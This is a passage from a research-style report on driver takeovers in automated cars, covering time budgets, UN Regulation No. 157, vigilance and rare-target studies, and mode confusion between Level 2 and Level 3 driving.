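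Whether a car can give that much notice depends on why the driver needs to take over. The car's map shows where the motorway ends, so the car can request a takeover kilometres in advance. Low sun is also partly predictable from the time of day and the direction of the road, so a cautious developer could have the car hand over control before a bend that turns it towards the sun.

The software cannot predict that it will miss the stopped van in the earlier example, because it would first have to detect the van. Suppose the car nevertheless detects that something is wrong as soon as the van comes within camera range at 150 metres. At 130 km/h, the driver has 4.2 seconds before reaching the van. If she brakes fully after the average response time of 2.72 seconds, she has 52 metres left but needs about 82 to stop, so she hits the van at nearly 80 km/h. To give her a ten-second budget within those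 150 metres, the car would have to travel at 54 km/h or less.

In the real-vehicle tests mentioned above, two cars at the limits of their automation drifted out of their lane and issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left it. Both warnings were shorter than 0.69 seconds, the shortest average takeover time for any group in Zhang and colleagues' collection. A driver in either car would have needed to notice the drift herself, whatever level of automation its maker claimed.

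Any experiment on time budgets is limited in what it can establish because, in the simulator, the experimenter knows where the wreck is and can issue the request seven seconds before the car reaches it. Zhang and colleagues therefore end by asking engineers for longer-range sensors, or for cars that can send one another warnings.

### From the first input to control of the car

Drivers may make their first deliberate movement before they know what is around them. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, whether they had five seconds to take over or seven. The researchers point out that these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if a car had been in the blind spot. Two drivers in the five-second group swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free.

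Drivers also braked to give themselves more time. Those with more time more often just steered around the accident, and manual drivers did so most often. With a five-second budget, maximum acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s² for drivers taking over from automation and 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78 m/s², so neither budget made up for the manual drivers' advantage of having already been watching the road. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the extra two seconds did not demonstrably make the manoeuvre gentler.

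A fast response to a takeover request may be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which short time budgets or high mental load led drivers to brake and steer quickly but dangerously. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* separates taking over from stabilisation, the period in which the driver resolves the problem and settles back into manual driving. It describes an earlier study in which some drivers, whose takeover times were probably good, pressed the brake but did nothing more to avoid the collision.

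Poor visibility matters most for misperception, but in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, it had no significant effect on how quickly drivers reacted or how long they then needed to control the car. The 30 participants drove 18 simulated scenarios with different visibility distances, and their reaction time averaged 3.12 seconds. Perhaps poor visibility is harmless to takeovers, but practice over 18 scenarios could have hidden an effect. Reaction time is also a poor measure of what a driver has seen, because she can respond to a chime as quickly in fog as in clear air.

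Researchers have no agreed measure of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues' review lists 38 indicators, from steering angle to heart rate, and some conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly can keep a large gap to the hazard, so the takeover rates as safe on one indicator and rough on another.

### Predicted takeover time plus a buffer

Since takeover times vary so much, Liang and colleagues argue in their review that no fixed time budget will suit everyone. They propose that the car estimate how long this driver will need in this situation, from sources such as the traffic around it and cameras that follow her gaze, and then add a buffer:

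Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre once the driver has begun to act. Subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies had recommended gave an estimated average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

That estimate is weaker than it looks because the average mostly reflects the longest budgets that researchers tested. Liang and colleagues tabulate 11 studies with recommended budgets between 5 and 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. Gold and colleagues tested five and seven seconds and recommended at least seven. Wu and colleagues tested up to 15 and recommended 15. These studies show that more time was better than less over the range tested.

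*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports the same group's own experiment. Fifty-seven people each took over control nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, with a collision in the lane seven seconds ahead. The researchers varied the traffic density and the difficulty of a memory task. Denser traffic made drivers brake and steer harder and feel less safe. The harder memory task also made them feel less safe but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

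Results were best when five or six seconds remained after the driver's first input, which the researchers take as the optimal buffer. But they did not assign buffers to drivers. The time budget was always seven seconds, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the driver's takeover time, and a driver with a six-second buffer had reacted within about a second. The result could mean that more time helps, or that quick drivers are better at takeovers. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give similar drivers different budgets.

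A rule derived from the participants' stated preferences adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time when that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer. For the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, this gives a budget of 9.07 seconds, or 327 metres at 130 km/h. Because the added time drops after three seconds, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1, gets only 8.40. The rule matched the participants' preferences with a 13% smaller average error than a flat seven seconds did, but it was derived from those same preferences, and nobody has yet driven with it.

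### Can a time budget be too long?

In both papers, Liang and colleagues claim that overly long time budgets do harm. In the review, they describe an inverted U in which outcomes improve as the budget grows, peak, and then decline. They reason that a driver who hears a request and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm or go back to her film.

They call this curve qualitative and propose experiments to test it. Their own experiment could not test it because it used only a seven-second budget, which gave nobody too much time, and most participants wanted more. The curve levels off between five and six seconds, which is also where the data end, because few people can respond to a request in much less than a second.

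Evidence on longer budgets is mixed. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, with little gain in safety beyond that. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the meta-analysis) varied the interval between two successive warnings. Drivers preferred seven seconds, and at nine seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15 seconds.

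These findings make it likely that the benefit of extra time levels off, but they do not show that a long budget causes crashes. Liang and colleagues' curve combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high past the peak. The false-alarm argument deserves a proper test, since a driver who has learned to ignore early requests might ignore one that matters, but for now it would be a poor reason to shorten a budget. It also matters little for sudden perception failures, where Liang and colleagues concede that the car has no spare time to allocate.

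### What the car must do if nobody responds

UN Regulation No. 157 governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, the Level 3 features that drive a car along a motorway. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, the system must issue it as soon as it detects the event.

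The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and must intensify its warning within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. This may not start until ten seconds after the demand began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its lane and at no more than 4 m/s². If a collision is imminent at any point, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

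At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed for the full ten seconds and then braked at that rate would stop after 19 seconds and 524 metres. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver needed 25.7 seconds to take over, by which time the car would already have stopped. From 60 km/h, the car would stop after about 200 metres.

Ten seconds is longer than nearly all the average takeover times in the experiments and most of the budgets that researchers have recommended. In the simulator, a driver who does nothing hits the wreck, but under the regulation her car stops, which leaves the serious but smaller danger of a stationary car in a motorway lane. Level 3 safety therefore depends much less on the slowest drivers than the experiments suggest, provided that the system detects its own problem.

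### Level 3 cars on sale

Very few people have used such a system. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022. The system was first limited to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 95 km/h in 2025. It gives drivers ten seconds to respond, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series, which is limited to 60 km/h.

The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, because demand was low and the system was expensive, and would concentrate on Level 2 assistance. Motoring journalists then reported that BMW had made a similar decision for its revised 7 Series. These reports date from early 2026, so either feature may have since returned to sale.

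A shift to Level 2 makes the driver responsible again for noticing failures, and it leaves researchers with fewer ordinary customers whose takeovers they could study. Commercial disappointment is not evidence of whether drivers responded to takeover requests.

### Prepared drivers and short drives

The simulator results probably overestimate how well drivers take over. Participants know they are in an experiment on automated driving, and they have usually practised a takeover before the measured one. They also get requests much sooner than a commuter, who might wait weeks for one. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' study waited about 14 minutes, and those in the 2025 experiment waited between 30 and 60 seconds before each of nine requests.

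Practice made drivers one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis tested the same people under several conditions. Real requests may be too rare to provide that practice, so these studies may underestimate takeover times on the road. Simulators may bias results the other way, since a driver who cannot be hurt has less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated that test drivers on real roads averaged only about 1.1 seconds, though these drivers are trained to expect trouble.

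The samples are too small to reveal rare failures. All 57 drivers in the 2025 experiment avoided a collision, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of about one driver in 20, by the rule of three and counting each driver once.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their mean takeover times are too short because drivers who did not respond before a collision have no takeover time to include. The car issued a takeover request in 486 of their 520 conditions, so drivers had to respond to the road without one in only 34.

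## Experiments on attention and unannounced failures

In the takeover experiments, nearly every driver had just heard or seen an alert. Without an alert, safety depends on M, the share of unannounced failures that the driver misses. Psychologists have been measuring something like M since the 1940s, at first with dials and later with flight simulators and cars.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his clock test, published in 1948, a person watches a pointer that moves round a dial in regular steps and reports the rare double steps. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to complete one without mistakes.

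In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that detection was reliably worse after the first half hour, for both sights and sounds. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

A detection rate can fall for more than one reason. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity (how well she can tell a signal from a non-signal) from her criterion (how much evidence she needs before she reports one). A tired driver might see the grey shape in the glare less clearly than she did an hour ago, or she might see it just as well but need more evidence to decide it is a van. Two papers published in 1963 disagreed about which of these changes during a watch. Klein and Feltmate find that the dispute is still open and that recent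 work casts doubt on the role of sensitivity. They also point to a simpler possibility, that the observer stops attending for a while because she is daydreaming, looking elsewhere or asleep.

### Too much to do, or too little

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. The rival explanation is that the task is so monotonous that the observer's attention drifts. The first implies that drivers need less to do, while the second implies that they need more.

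Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the boredom explanation by asking people how much workload and stress they had experienced during two kinds of vigilance task. If people had stopped trying, they should not have found the work demanding. The results favoured the explanation that attentional resources are limited. But repeatedly returning one's attention to a dull screen can also be exhausting, so a high workload rating doesn't rule out mind-wandering.

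McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue in *Underload on the Road* that partial automation on a motorway gives drivers very little to do in monotonous surroundings, conditions in which underload should appear. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind-wandering.

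### Forty minutes in a simulated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) adapted the vigilance task to a driving simulator. The car drove itself for 40 minutes while participants watched for hazards that its automation could not detect. The hazards were cars stopped at junctions with their front ends sticking out into the lane, and they appeared among other cars that had stopped safely. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards by the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing.

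The same three researchers then tested whether overload was responsible. They had 60 students do a similar drive in fog, where a stopped car appeared every two seconds for half of them and every four seconds for the rest. Each car was visible for a third of a second, and about one in 19 protruded 38 centimetres into the lane. Students detected fewer of these dangerous cars when cars appeared more often, and also when they could not predict which side of the road the next one would appear on. Detection again fell with time, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second ten.

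The researchers concluded that overload was the likely cause, but more misses throughout a harder task do not explain why misses increase during the drive. Resource theory predicts that performance declines more steeply when the task is harder. The average decline was steeper with the harder task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

False alarms fell along with detections, and the calculated sensitivity declined while the criterion became more cautious. Klein and Feltmate warn that a person who stops responding for part of a watch would produce much the same pattern, so the result is also compatible with daydreaming. The task presents up to 30 cars a minute for a third of a second each. It is demanding by design, so its results may apply poorly to an empty motorway.

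The decline in vigilance is better supported than its explanation, since the decline has also appeared in production cars. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study of drivers in a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Their vigilance declined more with Level 2 assistance than in manual driving, and the size of the decline differed considerably between the cars.

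### A single failure

Drivers in these vigilance tasks knew that hazards would keep coming. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to a real unannounced failure by having the automation fail only once. One group flew a simulation that combined tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The group with all three jobs was worse at monitoring for the automation failure than people under manual control were at monitoring for engine malfunctions.

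More people in that group and in the simple-task group caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. The people who only monitored the engines caught it equally often in both periods. Neither overload nor boredom alone explains Molloy and Parasuraman's results, because detection declined in the busiest condition and the simplest one but not in the one between them. Perhaps both can cause the decline, but under different conditions.

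Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. With other tasks to do, they became much worse after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability stayed constant, an effect the researchers called complacency. However, the drivers in Greenlee's experiments got worse even though they had nothing to do but watch the road.

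Looking away from the road does not always impair hazard detection afterwards. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants did visual tasks of various lengths, then viewed a road scene and pressed a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away affected neither how many imminent hazards they detected nor how fast. The researchers suggest that such hazards capture attention automatically. But these participants knew that their job was to report hazards, whereas a driver using working automation must also decide whether she needs to deal with the hazard herself.

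### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested that decision on a test track with 106 Volvo employees who neither developed driving automation nor worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel while the car drove itself at about 70 km/h behind a robot-controlled lead car. After the automated car had driven almost faultlessly for 30 minutes, the lead car swerved and revealed a full garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle from a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car then hid it again.

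In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the test car, which braked by itself for the inflatable car. Only six drivers steered away, one of them before the automatic braking began. More than a third of the 30 had looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, but it reminded drivers whenever they looked away too much. One group of 16 drivers had read a manual that made them responsible for safety. The other 60 had attended a half-hour class, where they learned that the car would not detect objects in the road and watched videos of what to do. Half of these 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

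| Preparation and reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual; reminders to look at the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class; reminders to look at the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class; reminders to look at the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Class; reminders to look and to hold the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class; reminders to look and to hold the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

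Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders made drivers look at the road more, as intended, and none of the 76 fell asleep, but the reminders did not prevent the crashes. All five drivers in the manual group who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

Victor and colleagues attribute this to drivers' expectations. Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. Drivers who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. The car had braked and steered correctly for half an hour, and this experience seems to have influenced drivers more than the class did.

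A driver who waits to see what the car will do quickly runs out of time. At 70 km/h, the car travels 58 metres in three seconds. It needs 24 metres to stop under hard braking, at the 8 metres per second squared assumed for the stopped van. That leaves the driver 1.8 seconds to conclude that the car isn't going to brake and to press the pedal.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had hit the garbage bag had a reason to say they trusted the car. Attention also still mattered. Among drivers who had taken the class, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. No group drove manually, so it is unknown how many drivers would have crashed without automation.

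### When the target is rare

Drivers in the track experiment met one obstacle in half an hour. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied whether rarity itself makes people miss things, apart from how long they have been watching. They showed people images that sometimes contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

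Even rarer targets may be missed more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the rarest items were also harder to see, rarity would explain only part of this gap.

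The effect has not appeared in every experiment. One laboratory team found that people could catch their own mistakes when allowed to take back their last answer. The team concluded that people may know a target was there but respond too quickly, and that rarity might not generally cause high miss rates.

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested both this objection and the effect itself, using clips from dashboard cameras. Licensed drivers watched each clip for a third of a second, reported whether it contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly, and then learned whether they were right. They missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did. The gap remained in a separate experiment in which people could correct their answers, where they missed 18.0% and 34.1% of hazards respectively.

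Sensitivity hardly changed, but people needed more convincing when hazards were rare, so they also raised fewer false alarms. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined these data with other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip was and found that people missed even severe hazards more often when hazards were rare.

In another experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people missed 36.6% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of clips, and 56.9% when they appeared in 1%. This bears directly on whether M rises as failures become rarer. In a thousand clips, a person would miss about 37 hazards in the first case and 6 in the second. Making hazards ten times rarer made missed hazards only 6.4 times rarer, though that is still a large gain. The 56.9% figure is imprecise because each of the 32 participants saw only five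 hazards in that condition.

Whether this carries over to driving depends partly on feedback. When participants did not learn after each clip whether they had been right, they missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Drivers aren't told whether they have judged a scene correctly, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that they supply their own feedback, for example when they brake and realise they didn't need to. Supervising good automation may strengthen this feedback, because each time a driver tenses and the car handles the situation, she learns that she didn't need to intervene.

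A driver also has more to go on than a third of a second of video. She sees the van grow larger as she approaches it and has several chances to change her mind, but she has to brake or steer as well as notice. In an earlier simulator experiment described by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people driving continuously took longer to spot motorcycles when motorcycles were rare and buses common. The effect of rarity probably runs in the same direction in real driving, but the percentages from the video experiment cannot be applied there.

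### What has helped in experiments

Rest is the oldest remedy for declining attention. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the drop in detection and the slowing of responses. In Greenlee's second experiment, most of the decline came within the first 20 minutes, so a driver who takes a break every two hours would be resting too late. Rest also addresses only the part of the problem that grows with time, since a rested driver could still believe that the car will steer round the bag.

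Another way to break up a period of monitoring is to give the person some of the work back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, moved tasks between person and machine during a session. People monitored the automation better as a result, whether a model or their own performance determined when the tasks moved. A car could similarly ask the driver to drive manually for a few minutes on an easy stretch of road.

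In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) made rare targets more frequent by adding artificial ones, called probes, to a search task and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses. But when people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the probes. Eye tracking showed that the probes drew people's gaze towards features of the targets they had practised on. The probes did not change people's criterion for reporting a target.

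That is discouraging for cars, because engineers can stage only the failures they think of. Practice with imaginary pedestrians might do little to prepare drivers for a pale van in low sun. The track experiment accidentally tested the same idea. Fifteen minutes before the garbage bag, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. The drift should have warned all 16 that the car could fail, but five still hit the bag.

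Telling people about the problem has helped less than either rest or practice. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of the people in the condition where hazards were rarest that observers often miss rare hazards, and saw no significant benefit. Victor and colleagues' class had no detectable effect on crashes, although the study had too few drivers to rule out a weak effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, published in October 2025, reports success with motivation and with deliberately false feedback. A carmaker probably could not use false feedback without destroying drivers' trust in its warnings.

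#### Keeping the driver in control

If people are poor supervisors, engineers could reverse the roles. *Adaptive automation* describes backup automation, in which the driver drives and the computer takes over only when her eyes leave the road. In the opposite arrangement, the computer drives and the driver must take over by hand when she stops paying attention. In a simulator experiment with 91 participants, de Winter and colleagues compared supervised automation with several forms of backup. They proposed not telling the driver when the backup was active, so that she would be less able to rely on it.

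Backup automation keeps the driver in practice and gives her an obvious reason to watch the road, but misperception remains a risk. If she looks at her phone and the backup takes over when its cameras have lost the van, neither she nor the system detects it. Backup automation helps by keeping such moments short, whereas supervised automation relies on the driver's attention for the whole trip.

#### Displays of uncertainty

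A car could also show the driver an estimate of how reliable its perception is, for example with a bar that shrinks as the camera image deteriorates. This would turn some unannounced failures into announced ones. It would work best for gradual problems that the software can measure, such as fog or a dirty lens.

If the software classifies a van as sky with high confidence, the display shows no warning, and the driver may conclude that she need not look. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a driver without a display catches 60 of every 100 unannounced failures. With a display that flags 30 of the 100, she catches 27 of those 30. To do as well as before, she has to catch 33 of the 70 unflagged failures, or 47%. If the absence of a warning lowers her success on these from 60% to 40%, she catches 55 in total, fewer than without the display. If the display flagged 80 of the 100 and she caught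 the same share of flagged failures, her total would rise to 80, even with the same loss of attention to the rest.

An uncertainty display therefore needs testing on the failures it does not flag. In the breast X-ray example described earlier, readers did worst on such failures, though perhaps partly because those cases were harder to see.

Too many signals would cause a different problem, since a display that flickers at every shadow would probably soon lose its effect on drivers. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, published in March 2026, tested warning sounds with timing errors and false alarms. In comparable conditions, where a sound coincided with the start of a hazard, people responded after an average of 0.28 seconds if every trial contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds if only half did. The two figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that people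 adjust to how often a signal has indicated a real hazard.

### Failures every minute and failures every decade

Students in the second simulated drive met a dangerous car every 38 or 75 seconds. The car in the first worked example has an unannounced failure every 100,000 miles, or about every 1,700 hours at 60 miles an hour. That is about 80,000 times less often than the slower simulator rate. No experiment described here tested rates close to this, and there is no good reason to assume that a curve measured between 50% and 1% keeps the same shape at such low rates.

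People also learn what to look for when failures repeat. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* says its simulator drivers probably detected failures faster than drivers on real roads would, for reasons including the many failures they met, the absence of other traffic and the lack of distractions. It adds that the lack of motion and engine sound may have slowed detection. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study published in May 2026, drivers looked at an oncoming car sooner as the events went on and became less likely to react to pedestrians who never stepped out, so their later responses partly reflect what they had learned in the simulator.

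Victor and colleagues avoided most of this by surprising each driver with a single obstacle, but that gave them only one result per driver. With 76 drivers, the 28% crash share has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%. The result also does not transfer directly to the road. The drivers knew they were in a study, a safety driver was on board, and some of those who crashed said that hitting the target probably would not have been dangerous. On a real road, fear might have made them react faster. But they developed the trust they described in only half an hour, and an owner who has commuted in the same car for a year may trust it more, unless she has seen it make mistakes.

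In a better experiment, researchers would lend cars to ordinary drivers for several months and then stage one failure for each driver. They would need about 310 drivers to estimate a miss rate near 28% to within five percentage points. They would also have to decide where to stage the failures, because using a public road would endanger people, while drivers on a test track would be on their guard.

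## Mode confusion and inattention in vehicles on the road

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is responsible for driving. It can lead to inattention, because a driver who believes the car is responsible has little reason to watch the road. Both can precede a missed failure. Researchers can study them by riding along on public roads, but they have to stage a failure to measure how often drivers miss one.

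### From the cockpit to the car

The idea of mode confusion comes from aviation. A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with an input. Suppose a cockpit dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A pilot enters 33, meaning an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot is in the other mode and descends at 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, that is about four times as fast as she intended. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, classes such errors as a breakdown between human and machine. They require both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

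Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), drew on studies of pilots in "glass cockpit" airliners, which have computer screens in place of many dials. They argue that the flexibility of such aircraft makes more work for the pilot, who has to know how each mode works, choose the right one, and keep track of which is active and what it is doing. Designers who add modes without helping with this work create new ways to fail. Pilots describing these failures ask how they got into a mode, and some complain that they miss changes unless they stare at the display.

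A car has fewer modes than an airliner, but its driver has no co-pilot to notice a mistake and often has only seconds to correct it. In the simplest case of mode confusion, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, so nobody is steering. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reports that Wilson and colleagues observed drivers making this mistake with Level 2 driver assistance. Drivers also make the opposite mistake, which is usually less dangerous because a driver who thinks she is driving keeps watching the road.

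A driver can also know that the system is on but misjudge what it will do. The drivers who hit a garbage bag on the test track knew that the car was driving itself, but many expected it to avoid the bag. *Who is driving?*, a study for the Dutch road authority Rijkswaterstaat, defines mode confusion as uncertainty and misconceptions about who has what control over the driving task at any given moment. That definition is broad enough to include these drivers' mistake, though some researchers might not call it mode confusion.

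### One tap on the brake

A driver can also fail to notice a mode change, even one she caused herself. In the test car that Novakazi and colleagues used, pressing a button or the brake pedal switched off Level 2 assistance and returned the car to manual driving. This rule is sensible because a driver who brakes may well want control, but she may intend only to slow down.

A driver might be travelling at 80 km/h in such a car, with her hands resting on the wheel, when the lorry ahead slows a little and she taps the brake. The car slows and cancels its steering support. A symbol on the instrument panel changes, but she is looking at the lorry. The lorry then speeds up, she lifts her foot, and the car enters a gentle bend with a radius of 800 metres. She expects the car to follow the lane. If its wheels still point straight ahead and there are 80 centimetres between its tyres and the lane marking,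 the car reaches the marking after 36 metres, or 1.6 seconds.

The driver has a clue that the assistance is off, because the car is coasting when she expects it to regain speed. A design that cancelled only the steering and left cruise control running would remove that clue. The same confusion could arise in a car whose steering assistance switches off when the driver tugs lightly on the wheel. No component has failed in either case, so the car's log would record only that the driver switched off the assistance and then left her lane.

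A sound would make a mode change harder to miss, but it may not tell the driver what to do next. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 40 simulator drivers a sound and an icon when the automation switched off in a curve. Half reported not seeing the icon. Drivers unintentionally left their lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one described their takeover as successful.

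### Two kinds of automation in one car

Mode confusion should be more likely in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, because the driver's duties change between levels while the car appears to do much the same thing. Novakazi and colleagues tested this on a public highway near Gothenburg in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Their Volvo had a working Level 2 system, and a hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3.

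The 16 participants were daily commuters aged 23 to 70 whose own cars had adaptive cruise control. Before driving, they received written and spoken explanations of both systems and their duties with each. Level 3 was available only on certain stretches, in free-flowing traffic, at speeds up to 80 km/h. The drive lasted about 45 minutes, about 16 of them on stretches where Level 3 was available. Each participant used two displays, a sparse one and a redesigned one that gave clearer cues about responsibilities.

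| Error | Cases with the sparse display | Cases with the redesigned display | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Unnecessary or inappropriate action, such as trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Failure to do what the system required | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half of the 16 drivers were confused about the mode at least once, and there was about one case for every half hour of driving. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion is wide, from roughly 25% to 75%. The redesigned display did not reduce mode confusion. There were 15 cases with it and 10 with the other display, but the researchers did not design the experiment to compare the displays' effectiveness, so the difference does not show that the redesign increased confusion.

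The 25 cases also include mistakes with very different consequences. Some participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road at Level 3, which was safe but wasted the feature. Others let go of the wheel at Level 2 because they thought the system was hands-free, so they stopped doing part of their job. Novakazi and colleagues do not count the two groups separately, so their total can't be converted into a crash risk.

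Although only two drivers failed to do what the system required, their failures are worrying. When the car issued a takeover request at Level 3, these drivers moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would have given them control. They thought the car was warning them about their grip. A researcher who timed how quickly their hands returned to the wheel could have recorded prompt takeovers, even though the drivers did not know they were supposed to drive.

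Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, analysed what appear to be the same drives. They also found that drivers switched off Level 2 unintentionally and were confused about the mode after leaving Level 3. The test car always went from Level 3 to manual driving, never to Level 2, so a driver who expected some steering support after a takeover would have had none. In another on-road study, *Who's in charge?*, drivers of a car that offered Level 2 and Level 4 had trouble telling whether they or the car had control.

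#### Where the confusion came from

Novakazi and colleagues attribute 24 of their 25 cases to drivers not understanding what each system was for, and the other to habits from their own cars. Unnecessary and inappropriate actions had more varied causes. Some participants had read about automated driving in the media and assumed that the test car could do the same. One insisted that Level 3 could be used "anywhere, everywhere", although the instructions had limited it to highways.

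Owning a car may not correct a driver's mistaken ideas about what its features can do. Novakazi and colleagues cite a seven-month naturalistic study of drivers using newly bought cars with Level 1 and Level 2 features. How the drivers understood and used the features depended largely on their prior beliefs and experience. This is plausible, because a driver who wrongly believes her car can detect stopped vans will make most trips without discovering the mistake.

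The conclusion that displays cannot solve the problem is less secure. The researchers assigned each error to a single source, using video, the driver's remarks during the drive and an interview afterwards, but they concede that the sources overlap. They also tested only one redesign. A car that could not be switched directly from one automated mode to another, or that had only one such mode, might prevent more confusion than any symbol. Carmakers that drop Level 3 also remove this confusion.

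#### When confusion coincides with failure

The effect of mode confusion on M, the share of unannounced failures that the driver misses, depends on when the confusion occurs. If a Level 2 driver misses 30% of failures when she knows her role and all of them when she thinks the car is at Level 3, confusion during 2% of the failures raises M only from 30% to 31%.

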